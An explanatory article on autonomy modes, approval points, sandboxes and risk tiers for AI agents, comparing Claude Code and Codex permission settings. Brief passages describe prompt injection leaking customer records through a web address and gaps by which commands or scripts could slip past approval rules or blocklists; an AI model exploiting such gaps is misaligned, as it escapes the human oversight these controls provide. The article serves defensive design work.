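# Autonomy modes and human intervention points for AI agents

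## What autonomy modes and intervention points are

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, such as fixing a bug or settling a customer's complaint. An agent's supplier can let users choose how much the agent does before a person reviews the work. An autonomy mode is a named setting that determines which actions the agent can take without review, which need review and which the software blocks. An intervention point is a defined moment when a person can or must approve, correct, stop or take over the work.

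A developer at an online shop, for example, might ask a coding agent to find and fix the fault that makes the checkout page charge some customers twice for shipping. The agent reads the relevant files, edits a function and runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail because the test database on the developer's machine is out of date, so the agent deletes the database, builds a new one and reruns the tests, which pass. The job takes perhaps fifteen commands.

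In a mode that requires approval for each command, the developer sees the delete command before it runs. She can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to make a copy first. She also has to review fourteen other commands, most of them as harmless as listing a folder's contents. In a mode that requires approval only at the end, the agent runs the same fifteen commands while she does something else, and she then accepts or rejects the changed lines. If the old database held records she wanted, rejecting the changes will not bring them back. Both runs use the same model, instructions and commands, but the mode determines when she can step in and therefore which mistakes she can still prevent.

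The pause before a command is possible because the model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to take one action, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. The software around the model carries out the request, and it can wait for a person's answer before doing so. Other intervention points include the approval of a plan before any work starts and a stop button that works at any time. A sandbox is a technical boundary rather than an intervention point, and it limits which files, networks and systems an action can reach. If the agent had worked in a sandbox with its own copy of the database, the deletion would have done no harm in either mode.

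*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent connect this confusion to a practical problem, citing a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. If the agent's mode were clearly described, users would know in advance when to take over and how far the agent would go.

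### Capability, action space and autonomy

Capability is what the agent is able to do, for example whether its model is good enough to find the shipping fault. The action space is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, for example whether it can reach only the test database or also the live one that holds customers' orders. Autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person. The three often increase together in new products, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can change independently.

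*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of how an agent's action space and autonomy can vary separately. The paper calls the capacity to act "agency" and treats access to tools as one of the things that limit it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can still run all day in the background, processing large volumes of sums that nobody checks. It has more autonomy than an agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask its user for feedback.

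Usage data also suggest that an agent's autonomy depends on more than its capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, some with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to its summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the time Claude Code worked before stopping in the longest-running sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic infers that better models do not fully explain it, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The inference is reasonable, though session length is a rough measure, since a user who hands over a bigger job will also get a longer session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that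 experienced users let the agent run instead of approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. Counting approvals alone would therefore understate how much they intervene.

Policymakers have begun to draw the same distinctions. Under Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agents, as described in FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints that require human approval. The difference between limits and checkpoints matters to designers because asking the developer for approval works only if she reads the question, while removing the agent's permission to delete databases works even if nobody is paying attention.

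### Earlier scales of automation

Engineers were grading how work is divided between people and machines long before AI agents existed. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice to a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints a later version of the scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 it acts on its own. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

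If the person doesn't respond, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, a difference that is easy to overlook.

A single number per system is too coarse, as the shipping repair shows. In the mode that asks only at the end, the agent runs commands at roughly level 7, while the finished code waits for approval at level 5. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four classes of function, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A coding agent might search files freely and diagnose the fault unaided, yet wait for permission before it runs anything. The paper also uses how serious a decision's consequences are as one criterion for how far to automate it.

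Machine operators may want fewer distinctions between levels of autonomy than researchers do. Gawron notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight computer engaged for hours. An autonomy level, which is a position on a published scale, therefore differs from an autonomy mode, which is a setting that someone has to choose during a job.

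The best-known scale today is for driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known to engineers as J3016, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The scale is still in everyday use. For example, Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4. A level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so one car can operate at several levels in one trip. The level also describes the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what that party does. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

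In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explained that its main dividing line is whether the human or the system is driving. Up to Level 2, the human is driving and must watch the road at all times. From Level 3, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, though some features work only within set operating conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks, while at Level 4 the system must bring the car to safety by itself. Wendling rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". A maker cannot say that the car does all the driving and also require the person to keep watching in case it makes a mistake. An agent mode has the same contradiction if it lets commands run freely but relies on the user to spot trouble in a scrolling log.

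Wendling gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control centre steers the car around the obstacle remotely, the car counts as Level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre itself, it counts as Level 4.

### Five levels for AI agents

Feng and colleagues apply the idea to agents by asking what role the user has. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be another agent. To illustrate the levels, they use the same agent at each one, with the same model and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. They also give it the same request, which is to help its user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

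| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user controls | The example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on demand | The whole workflow; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The user searches and reads, while the agent suggests queries, summarises reports and completes code |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | The user can edit the agent's work and take it over at any point | The agent reads reports, and the user keeps the data analysis |
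| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the work and turns to the user when blocked or before consequential actions | The user approves or rejects, and can set in advance which actions need approval | The agent asks for login details and for a yes or no on the report's format |
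| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch | The agent delivers a finished report without a question |

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who can take over the work directly, like someone steering the stuck car. At level 3, the user is a consultant who can only say what should change, like someone sending the car instructions. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a bullet-pointed summary and asks for confirmation.

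Real modes do not always fit one level of Feng and colleagues' scale. The developer who approves every command has the control they require at level 1, approval before actions, but the agent wrote the plan, which is a feature of level 3 or 4. The scale combines who plans with who approves, and a product can separate them. The scale is therefore more useful as a vocabulary for roles than as a list of settings to copy.

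The main claim behind the scale is that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can give a highly capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, and a weaker agent can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The five versions of the research request are sketches that support this claim in part. They show that a developer could build one agent in five ways, but not that the agent would keep to the role it was given. At level 4, where the user is an approver, that role is of little use if the agent can't recognise which actions are consequential enough to raise with the user. Feng and colleagues list this problem as an open question, and they accept that capability influences autonomy.

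They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. The published version of the essay, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, says level 5 might be justified when the material is so complex that a user's corrections would introduce errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

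Feng and colleagues use these levels to propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests this body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. A change in the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, adding a tool that can alter a database or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would require renewal. Minor changes could go through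 a faster procedure.

The test they sketch for finding an agent's level does not fit well with their main claim. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, a standby user becomes more involved each round, first approving, then advising and so on, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round because its developer built it to stop and wait for an answer, which is a design decision, or because its model is too weak for the task, which is not. A certificate based on this test alone could therefore change with a better model, even if the developer changed none of the approval rules.

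### The same level in different work

An agent's autonomy level does not show how serious a careless approval would be. Suppose two agents both operate at level 4, with the user as approver. One drafts a newsletter and asks before it settles on the final layout, so a careless approval means that somebody rewrites a paragraph before the newsletter goes out. The other pays suppliers and asks before it releases a batch of two hundred payments, so a careless approval may lose the money.

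Liu and colleagues' risk framework scores autonomy separately from action authority (what the agent may do). These are two of its twelve dimensions, which also include reversibility and blast radius (how many people a mistake could affect). Each dimension scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For action authority, read-only or advisory work scores 1, creating or modifying content scores 2, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3. A single 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that an average can't hide a serious danger. An agent with full transaction authority and a 1 on everything else would average (3 + 11 × 1) / 12, or about 1.17, well below the 1.5 at which an average alone lifts an agent out of the low tier. Under the rule, that agent is high risk even if its user directs every action.

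The same framework places every level 5 agent in the high tier, whatever its work. This puts the unsupervised calculator in the same tier as an agent that moves money, which is hard to defend if nothing else depends on the sums. Autonomy is a poor guide to risk until someone has specified what the agent can access and what harm a mistake would do. Both are specified by task category, which is a kind of work similar enough in its actions and possible harms to share one set of modes and one risk assessment. Drafting newsletters and paying suppliers belong in separate categories, even when one company uses the same model for both.

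## Describing the task category and the conditions assessed

Before anyone chooses modes for an agent, someone has to write an assessment record. It lists the agent's possible actions and describes its execution conditions: the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data, environment, users, volume and staffing. Choosing modes requires this record because a rule such as "ask before payments" is useless if nobody knows which tools can make payments. Reviewers also need it later to compare the agent with the agent as it was when first assessed.

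One reason to start with actions is legal. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, set out what a company must do to sell an agent in the European Union. Most agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools, but the rules that apply to them depend on the field of work, the actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applicants falls into the EU AI Act's high-risk class, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency duties. Nannini and colleagues therefore call an exhaustive inventory of actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people the provider's foundational task. For each tool, they ask whether it processes personal data, works with an internet-connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector, since each of these can bring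 in another law.

Oddly, their own compliance sequence puts the inventory of actions at step 9, after risk management at step 4. A designer should do the inventory first, because nobody can judge the risk of an action that isn't listed.

### The action inventory

The inventory has one row for each action class, a group of actions that reach the same systems and can do similar harm. Each row starts with the action and the system it reaches. "Deletes a database" is incomplete because deleting the shop's live database could erase every open order, while deleting the test database would only set work back a few minutes.

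Some tools make this step easy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a web browser or runs any code. The assessor can fill in almost all of a narrow tool's row from its name. A command line is general-purpose, and the agent in the shipping repair could use it both to list a folder and to delete a database. For general-purpose tools, the assessor has to work from which accounts, files, networks and passwords the tool can reach.

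The next entry records whether the action reads or writes. The laboratory agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) has more than 40 tools. The read-only ones run automatically, and those that change something need the user's approval. This split is quick to make, but it puts a change that someone can undo in a minute in the same class as one that uses up a sample.

The inventory therefore also needs to record how hard each write is to undo. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) separate writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They also argue that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised it. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the records are lost whether or not the developer approved the deletion.

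How hard it is to undo an action can depend on the recipient. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. They consider sending easy to undo, partly because the recipients can correct a misdirected document. By contrast, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives emails to external parties as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. Both judgements are reasonable, so the row should name the recipient.

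The worst plausible loss is usually larger than the loss from one action. Suppose an agent can pay suppliers up to $500 at a time and makes 200 payments a day, and the accounts team checks the totals every five working days. A systematic error could cost $500 × 200 × 5 = $500,000 before anyone noticed. A technical cap makes the estimate more certain. IMDA describes a payroll agent used by Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. The company's human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits.

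The data entry should cover everything the agent can see, including data the job doesn't require. Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in social assistance applications. According to IMDA, the agent included personal details the applications did not need in a significant number of cases. The last entry, the people affected, should include those who never use the agent, such as the shop's customers.

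Actions in different rows can also combine to create a risk. An agent that can read customer records and fetch web pages could leak the records by putting them in a web address, even though both rows are labelled "read". An outsider could cause this by planting text in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Listing every combination is impractical because, as Nannini and colleagues note, *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* sequences, so ten tools over five steps allow up to 100,000. IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. The assessor can then concentrate on routes that begin with an outsider's text and end with an action that sends or changes something.

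### The execution conditions

An inventory shows what could go wrong but gives little indication of how likely it is. The likelihood depends on the conditions, starting with the model. Safin and Balta argue that a task that needs human approval under a weaker model may be safe to delegate to a stronger one. The record should therefore give the exact model version and the full text of the instructions.

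The record should also list the agent's tools and its permissions on each, because the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. Tool quality matters too, since an agent that relies on a search tool with out-of-date results will repeat its errors. Some agents can find and connect to new tools while they run, and Nannini and colleagues warn that an assessment of such an agent may describe a set of tools that has since changed. The simplest remedy is to forbid new connections. Otherwise, the record has to state which ones the agent may make.

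An agent's users and environment can change its risk even when the technology stays much the same. IMDA describes Stability Solutions, a company with 26 in-house agents that share as much company information as possible. When the company built its first agent for outsiders, it judged the risk to be higher because outsiders might manipulate the agent. It gave the agent a separate, curated set of data, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

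The record should include both the number of approval requests and the number of reviewers. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 hours. Two full-time reviewers can't do that in a day, even if the policy requires it.

### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA's framework treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood. It lists five factors for each, and access to external systems appears in both lists.

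| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| External systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web or sends data to third parties |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database with a few set tools | Writes to it, or controls a whole computer |
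| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails external parties |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Built in-house, with full visibility | Supplied by a vendor that discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to one another |

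IMDA's framework separates action space from autonomy, as Feng and colleagues do, but it treats autonomy as depending on the agent's instructions as well as the user's involvement. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement, even if nobody monitors either one. In IMDA's example, a software agent with a small action space and more autonomy can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything. With a larger action space and less autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

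The table lists autonomy as a factor that affects likelihood, while most of the action-space factors affect impact. Closer supervision makes errors less likely to get through, but only a smaller action space or an easier way to undo errors reduces the damage from those that do.

IMDA does not weight the factors or set cut-off scores, and it says the list is not exhaustive. The list omits volume and the supply of reviewers, although IMDA notes elsewhere in the framework that the speed of agents makes real-time oversight difficult.

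### Sorting agents into risk tiers

ARC, Liu and colleagues' twelve-dimension scoring method, covers many of the same topics but assigns each agent a risk tier that determines the recommended controls. Low-tier agents need documentation and audit logs, medium-tier agents need additions such as a kill switch, and high-tier agents need measures such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

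Only the highest score and the autonomy level determine the result. The average of the twelve scores never changes it, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk.

Liu and colleagues apply the method to seven typical agents, and the results show how much the ratings depend on the scorer. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet give them a 1 for action authority instead of the 3 that the rubric sets for full authority over transactions. As a result, these agents are rated medium risk instead of high. An autocomplete tool for programmers is also rated medium, although another table in the paper lists low as the expected rating for such tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and call their scores illustrative.

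Four of the seven agents are in the high tier, three are in the medium tier and none are in the low tier. This tiering is a sensible way to alert a risk committee, but it does little to help a designer choose modes, because one dangerous tool puts everything the agent does in the same tier.

Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, avoids this problem by scoring types of work instead of whole agents. Before its IT support agent went live, Dayos assessed each type of ticket by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, went into the lowest tier and 30% into the middle one. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

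### Finding the boundary of a category

An assessor can check whether a task category is too wide by asking whether one set of modes would suit both its least harmful and most harmful actions. "Browser agent" fails this test if it covers both reading the news and making payments. Rules strict enough for payments would interrupt the user whenever the agent opened an article, and relaxing them to prevent this would let payments go through without adequate checks.

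The category should be split in two, and each part needs its own permissions. An agent assigned only to read news can still make payments if its browser is logged in to the company's bank. It is increasingly tempting to define categories this broadly. Stein estimates that tools for taking action rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, driven by general-purpose tools that let an agent use a computer or browser. The estimate is based on downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called a tool.

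A category is too narrow if each customer needs a separate assessment. A shop with 3,000 customers would need 3,000 records, and nobody would keep them up to date. If two records differ only in the customer's name, they belong in the same category. But a hospital might need its own category if its orders reveal patients' illnesses, because the record's entry for data would change.

Everyday labels are a poor guide to the boundary between tiers. Dayos puts "access requests" in its lowest tier and "permission modifications" in its highest, yet granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. Dayos also considers every action in its lowest tier reversible, but someone whose access is withdrawn still knows what they read. Sorting by both the action and the system it affects would separate access to a lunch rota from access to the payroll.

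Even a well-defined category contains cases that need different treatment. Nannini and colleagues object to a rule that all financial actions need approval, because it treats a routine small payment like a large one near a sanctions-screening threshold. They propose a hierarchy of domain, process, decision type and individual action, in which each level inherits the risk profile of the one above unless someone overrides it. Under this scheme, "release a supplier payment" could be the category, with limits on payment size and destination set within it.

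Clear limits also make a category testable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) borrows an idea from automated driving, the operational design domain, which is the declared set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Testers can sample that range and state how much of it they covered, which they could not do for a category as loosely defined as "browsing". In October, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that Singapore's starter kit for testing agents checks the tools used, the data accessed and the decisions made. Testers can compare all three with a good record.

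### A specimen record for a coding agent

The record below is an invented example for the online shop's coding agent. Its action classes resemble those Tencent uses for its coding agent, CodeBuddy, as IMDA describes them. Its limits resemble those of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which at first offered coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers.

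**Task category:** fixing faults in the shop's website code, up to a proposed change that a developer must review before release.

| Action and system | Access | Undoing it | Worst plausible loss | Data | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the code repository | Read | Nobody can recall what has left the company | A stored password reaches the model's supplier | Code, settings | Shop, customers |
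| Edit files in a working copy | Write | Minutes, if the developer has saved a version | A day's unsaved work | Code | Developer |
| Run commands in a sandbox with a copied test database | Write | Ten minutes to rebuild | An hour's delay | Made-up orders | Developer |
| Fetch pages from five listed documentation sites | Read, but a request can carry data out | Nobody can recall a leak | Code leaks after a prompt injection | Code, web pages | Shop |
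| Propose a change in the shared repository | Write | Minutes before release; days of refunds afterwards | A missed error overcharges 800 orders a day by $6 each, or $4,800 a day | Code | Customers |

| Condition | What the assessment covered |
|---|---|
| Model and instructions | One named model version; instruction file, version 12 |
| Tools and permissions | The five action classes above; no new tool connections |
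| Environment | Sandbox on developers' machines; no live passwords |
| Users | Six employed developers, all trained on the agent |
| Volume | Up to 12 tasks a day, with about 15 commands each |
| Reviewers | Two senior developers with an hour a day each, or ten minutes per task |
| Outside the assessment | Releasing code, the live database, the payment system, use by contractors |
| Owner and date | Head of engineering, 1 December 2026 |

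## Choosing a small set of modes

The assessment record lists what the agent can do. Each mode needs a setting for each of those actions: run it, ask a person, send it to a reviewer model (a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in a person's place) or refuse it. The setting can also depend on the environment, such as whether the agent works in a sandbox and whether anyone is there to respond. A set of modes is complete when every combination of mode, action class and environment has exactly one setting, so three modes, seven action classes and two environments need 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 settings.

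Short descriptions of modes rarely include them all. Suppose the online shop's coding agent has an "Edit freely" mode with three rules: file edits run without approval, commands need approval, and changes to settings files need approval.

| Action | Matching rules | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the shipping function | File edits run | Run |
| Edit the settings file with the test database's address | File edits run; settings changes need approval | Both run and ask |
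| Fetch a page from a documentation site | None | None |
| Run the tests at 3 a.m. | Commands need approval | Ask, but nobody is there |

Two rules apply to the settings file because it belongs to two action classes. The designer can give settings files their own class or decide in advance which rule takes precedence. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies the strictest matching rule to commands, as Crosley (2026) explains in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. A rule that forbids a command overrides one that prompts the user, which overrides one that allows it.

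No rule covers the documentation page. The safest way to close such gaps is to refuse any action that isn't listed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), which proposes adjusting an agent's authority while it runs, applies this rule to consequential actions.

A mode that asks for approval needs a fallback for when no user is there to answer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent denies any call that needs approval when it runs without a user. Crosley warns that the interactive version of Codex stalls at the first approval prompt. Both outcomes are safe, but a stalled agent can't try another route.

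With these repairs, the shop could offer three modes. The table below gives the answers when a developer is present. When nobody is present, every "ask" becomes "refuse".

| Action class | Read only | Step by step | Hands-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the repository | Run | Run | Run |
| Edit code in the working copy | Refuse | Ask | Run |
| Edit settings files | Refuse | Ask | Ask |
| Run commands in the sandbox | Refuse | Ask | Run |
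| Fetch pages from the listed sites | Ask | Ask | Reviewer model |
| Propose a change in the shared repository | Refuse | Ask | Ask |
| Anything else | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The limits in a table like this hold only if software enforces them. In the hands-off mode, commands run freely, and a command can change a settings file as easily as the agent's editing tool can. The sandbox therefore has to make those files read-only, or a command could bypass the "ask" in the third row. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps the folders that hold its own configuration and the project's version history read-only, even where the agent can write to everything around them.

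### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. They differ in which actions run without a permission prompt and in what happens to the other actions.

| Mode | Runs without a prompt | Everything else | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands, such as making a folder or moving a file | Claude Code asks | Code that the user reviews as it changes |
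| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that a reviewer model approves where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan | Exploring code before changing it |
| `auto` | Almost everything, with a reviewer model checking in the background | The reviewer model blocks it | Long tasks with fewer prompts |
| `dontAsk` | Tools the user approved beforehand | Claude Code refuses | Automated tests and scripts |
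| `bypassPermissions` | Everything except a few actions that no mode approves automatically | Claude Code asks, or refuses if nobody is there | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Manual, `acceptEdits`, `auto` and `bypassPermissions` give the agent increasing freedom, roughly in that order. The other two modes, plan mode and `dontAsk`, don't fit that order. Plan mode can be looser than Manual for commands, because a reviewer model may approve them without involving the user, but it is stricter for edits, which Manual allows one approval at a time. The `dontAsk` mode is for jobs where nobody is available to answer a prompt. In Anthropic's example, an automated job is allowed to run the test suite and read files. If the agent in the shipping repair tried to delete the test database during such a job, Claude Code would block the deletion.

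A mode in Claude Code is a baseline, because users can add rules that approve or block particular tools. A block applies in every mode. An approval can make a mode's name misleading, as in the settings file published with *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science experiment. The file selects `acceptEdits`, a mode in which Claude Code normally asks before running most commands, but an added rule approves every shell command in advance. The file also blocks two common download commands by name, but a short script could fetch a web page without them. Keeping the agent off the web therefore depends on the sandbox, which the file also turns on.

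The sandbox is a separate control in Claude Code too. For users who want fewer prompts without a reviewer model, Anthropic suggests Manual mode with a sandbox where commands run automatically. The status bar still shows "manual mode on", although the user no longer approves most commands. To know what the agent can do in a session, a user has to check the mode, the added rules and the sandbox.

### Codex's sandbox, approval policy and reviewer

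OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three separate settings for Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can access. `read-only` prevents changes, `workspace-write` allows them inside the project folder, and `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's limits. The approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask. Under `on-request`, it asks before going beyond the sandbox, and under `never`, it doesn't ask. The reviewer setting sends each request to the user or to a reviewer model.

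That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, but only nine are distinct because the reviewer setting has no effect under `never`, which produces no requests to review.

| Sandbox mode | `on-request`, user reviews | `on-request`, model reviews | `never` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Documented as "Safe read-only browsing" | No name | Documented for automated jobs |
| `workspace-write` | Menu: "Ask for approval" | Menu: "Approve for me" | No name |
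| `danger-full-access` | No name | No name | Menu: "Full access" |

OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese version of its permissions page) describes a menu with only three of the nine as named modes. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an audit of Codex's source code as it stood in August, used the same three.

The full count is much larger. A third kind of approval policy, called granular, lets a user switch each of five types of prompt on or off, and Codex automatically rejects requests of the types that are off. That gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the policy and 3 × (2 + 32) × 2 = 204 combinations in theory, not counting extra folders, network rules or custom profiles. Many of them would behave almost identically, and few people could say how any given one differs from those most like it.

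Codex used to have another approval policy, `untrusted`, which let it run commands from a list of known-safe reads and required approval for the rest. Crosley reports that OpenAI removed it in version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026. When he tested the next version, Codex would not start with the old value in its settings. OpenAI's documentation still listed the policy on 25 August, so a designer or auditor who relied on it that week would have had an incorrect table of modes.

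The removal also left a gap, because Crosley's suggested replacement, `on-request`, is looser in a writable project folder. If the test database in the shipping repair were a file in that folder, Codex would have asked before deleting it under `untrusted`, but under `on-request` it would delete the file without asking because the deletion stays inside the sandbox. Rules for individual commands can bring back some prompts, although Crosley notes that OpenAI's documentation limits those rules to commands that run outside the sandbox.

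Codex now works much like its main rival, Claude Code, despite its separate settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that both check fixed rules, then use a reviewer model, and fall back on a person or the operating system's sandbox.

### One ladder or separate settings

A ladder is a list of modes in which each one allows everything the previous one does, and more. This makes it easy to tell which of two modes is stricter. Posit, which makes data-science software, has four modes for its assistant: restricted, normal, auto and YOLO (short for "you only live once"). An administrator can set the most permissive mode allowed, and Posit's *Permissions & Trust* explains that users can still choose any stricter one.

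Combinations of separate settings can't always be ranked by strictness. In the Codex table, an agent with `read-only` and `on-request` can change nothing unaided, but it could do almost anything with the user's approval. An agent with `workspace-write` and `never` can rewrite the whole project without asking, but it can't leave the project folder. Shajari's paper treats authority in general as a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. An administrator therefore has to limit each setting separately. OpenAI does this for its own employees. The configuration in its *running codex safely* permits the two restricted sandbox modes and omits `danger-full-access`, which removes the bottom row of the table.

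In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani objects to ladders for a different reason. Steve Yegge's popular scale runs from using no AI to building one's own system for coordinating agents. Osmani argues that this scale merges two questions, how much one agent may do on its own and how well a person can coordinate many agents, and he proposes a separate axis for each.

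Osmani then combines both axes into a single scale of six levels, because coordination only becomes important near the top and one scale is simpler to explain. The result illustrates his own objection. Ten agents that search the shop's code for bugs in parallel, without changing anything, are at level 4. One agent that edits code until the checkout page reaches a speed target is at level 3, even though it can do more damage. This isn't a flaw for his purpose, which is to describe how engineers work, but a product menu built on his scale would put the riskier job at the lower level.

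Permission menus have the same difficulty with an agent that has wide freedom inside a sealed container. A ladder puts that agent at the top because nobody approves its actions, even if it can't reach anything of value. Claude Code handles this case with `bypassPermissions`, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, but the mode doesn't provide the isolation. In Codex, combining `workspace-write` with `never` removes the prompts and sets a boundary. That combination is one of the four without a name, so the menu omits the case that best justifies separate settings.

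The isolation of such a container matters more than the setting. OpenAI's documentation allows `danger-full-access` inside a Docker container when Codex's own sandbox can't run there, but warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

The usual reply to all this is that people need few choices. OpenAI engineer Dylan Hurd made a similar argument in February when he retired another approval policy, `on-failure`. In the change note, Hurd (2026), *chore(core) Deprecate approval_policy*, he explained that the policy performed worse than `on-request` and that the team wanted fewer configurations that worked much better. Other companies' products also have few modes. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists three for its coding agent, Anthropic offers three for Claude in the Chrome browser, and the open-source agent goose has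 four.

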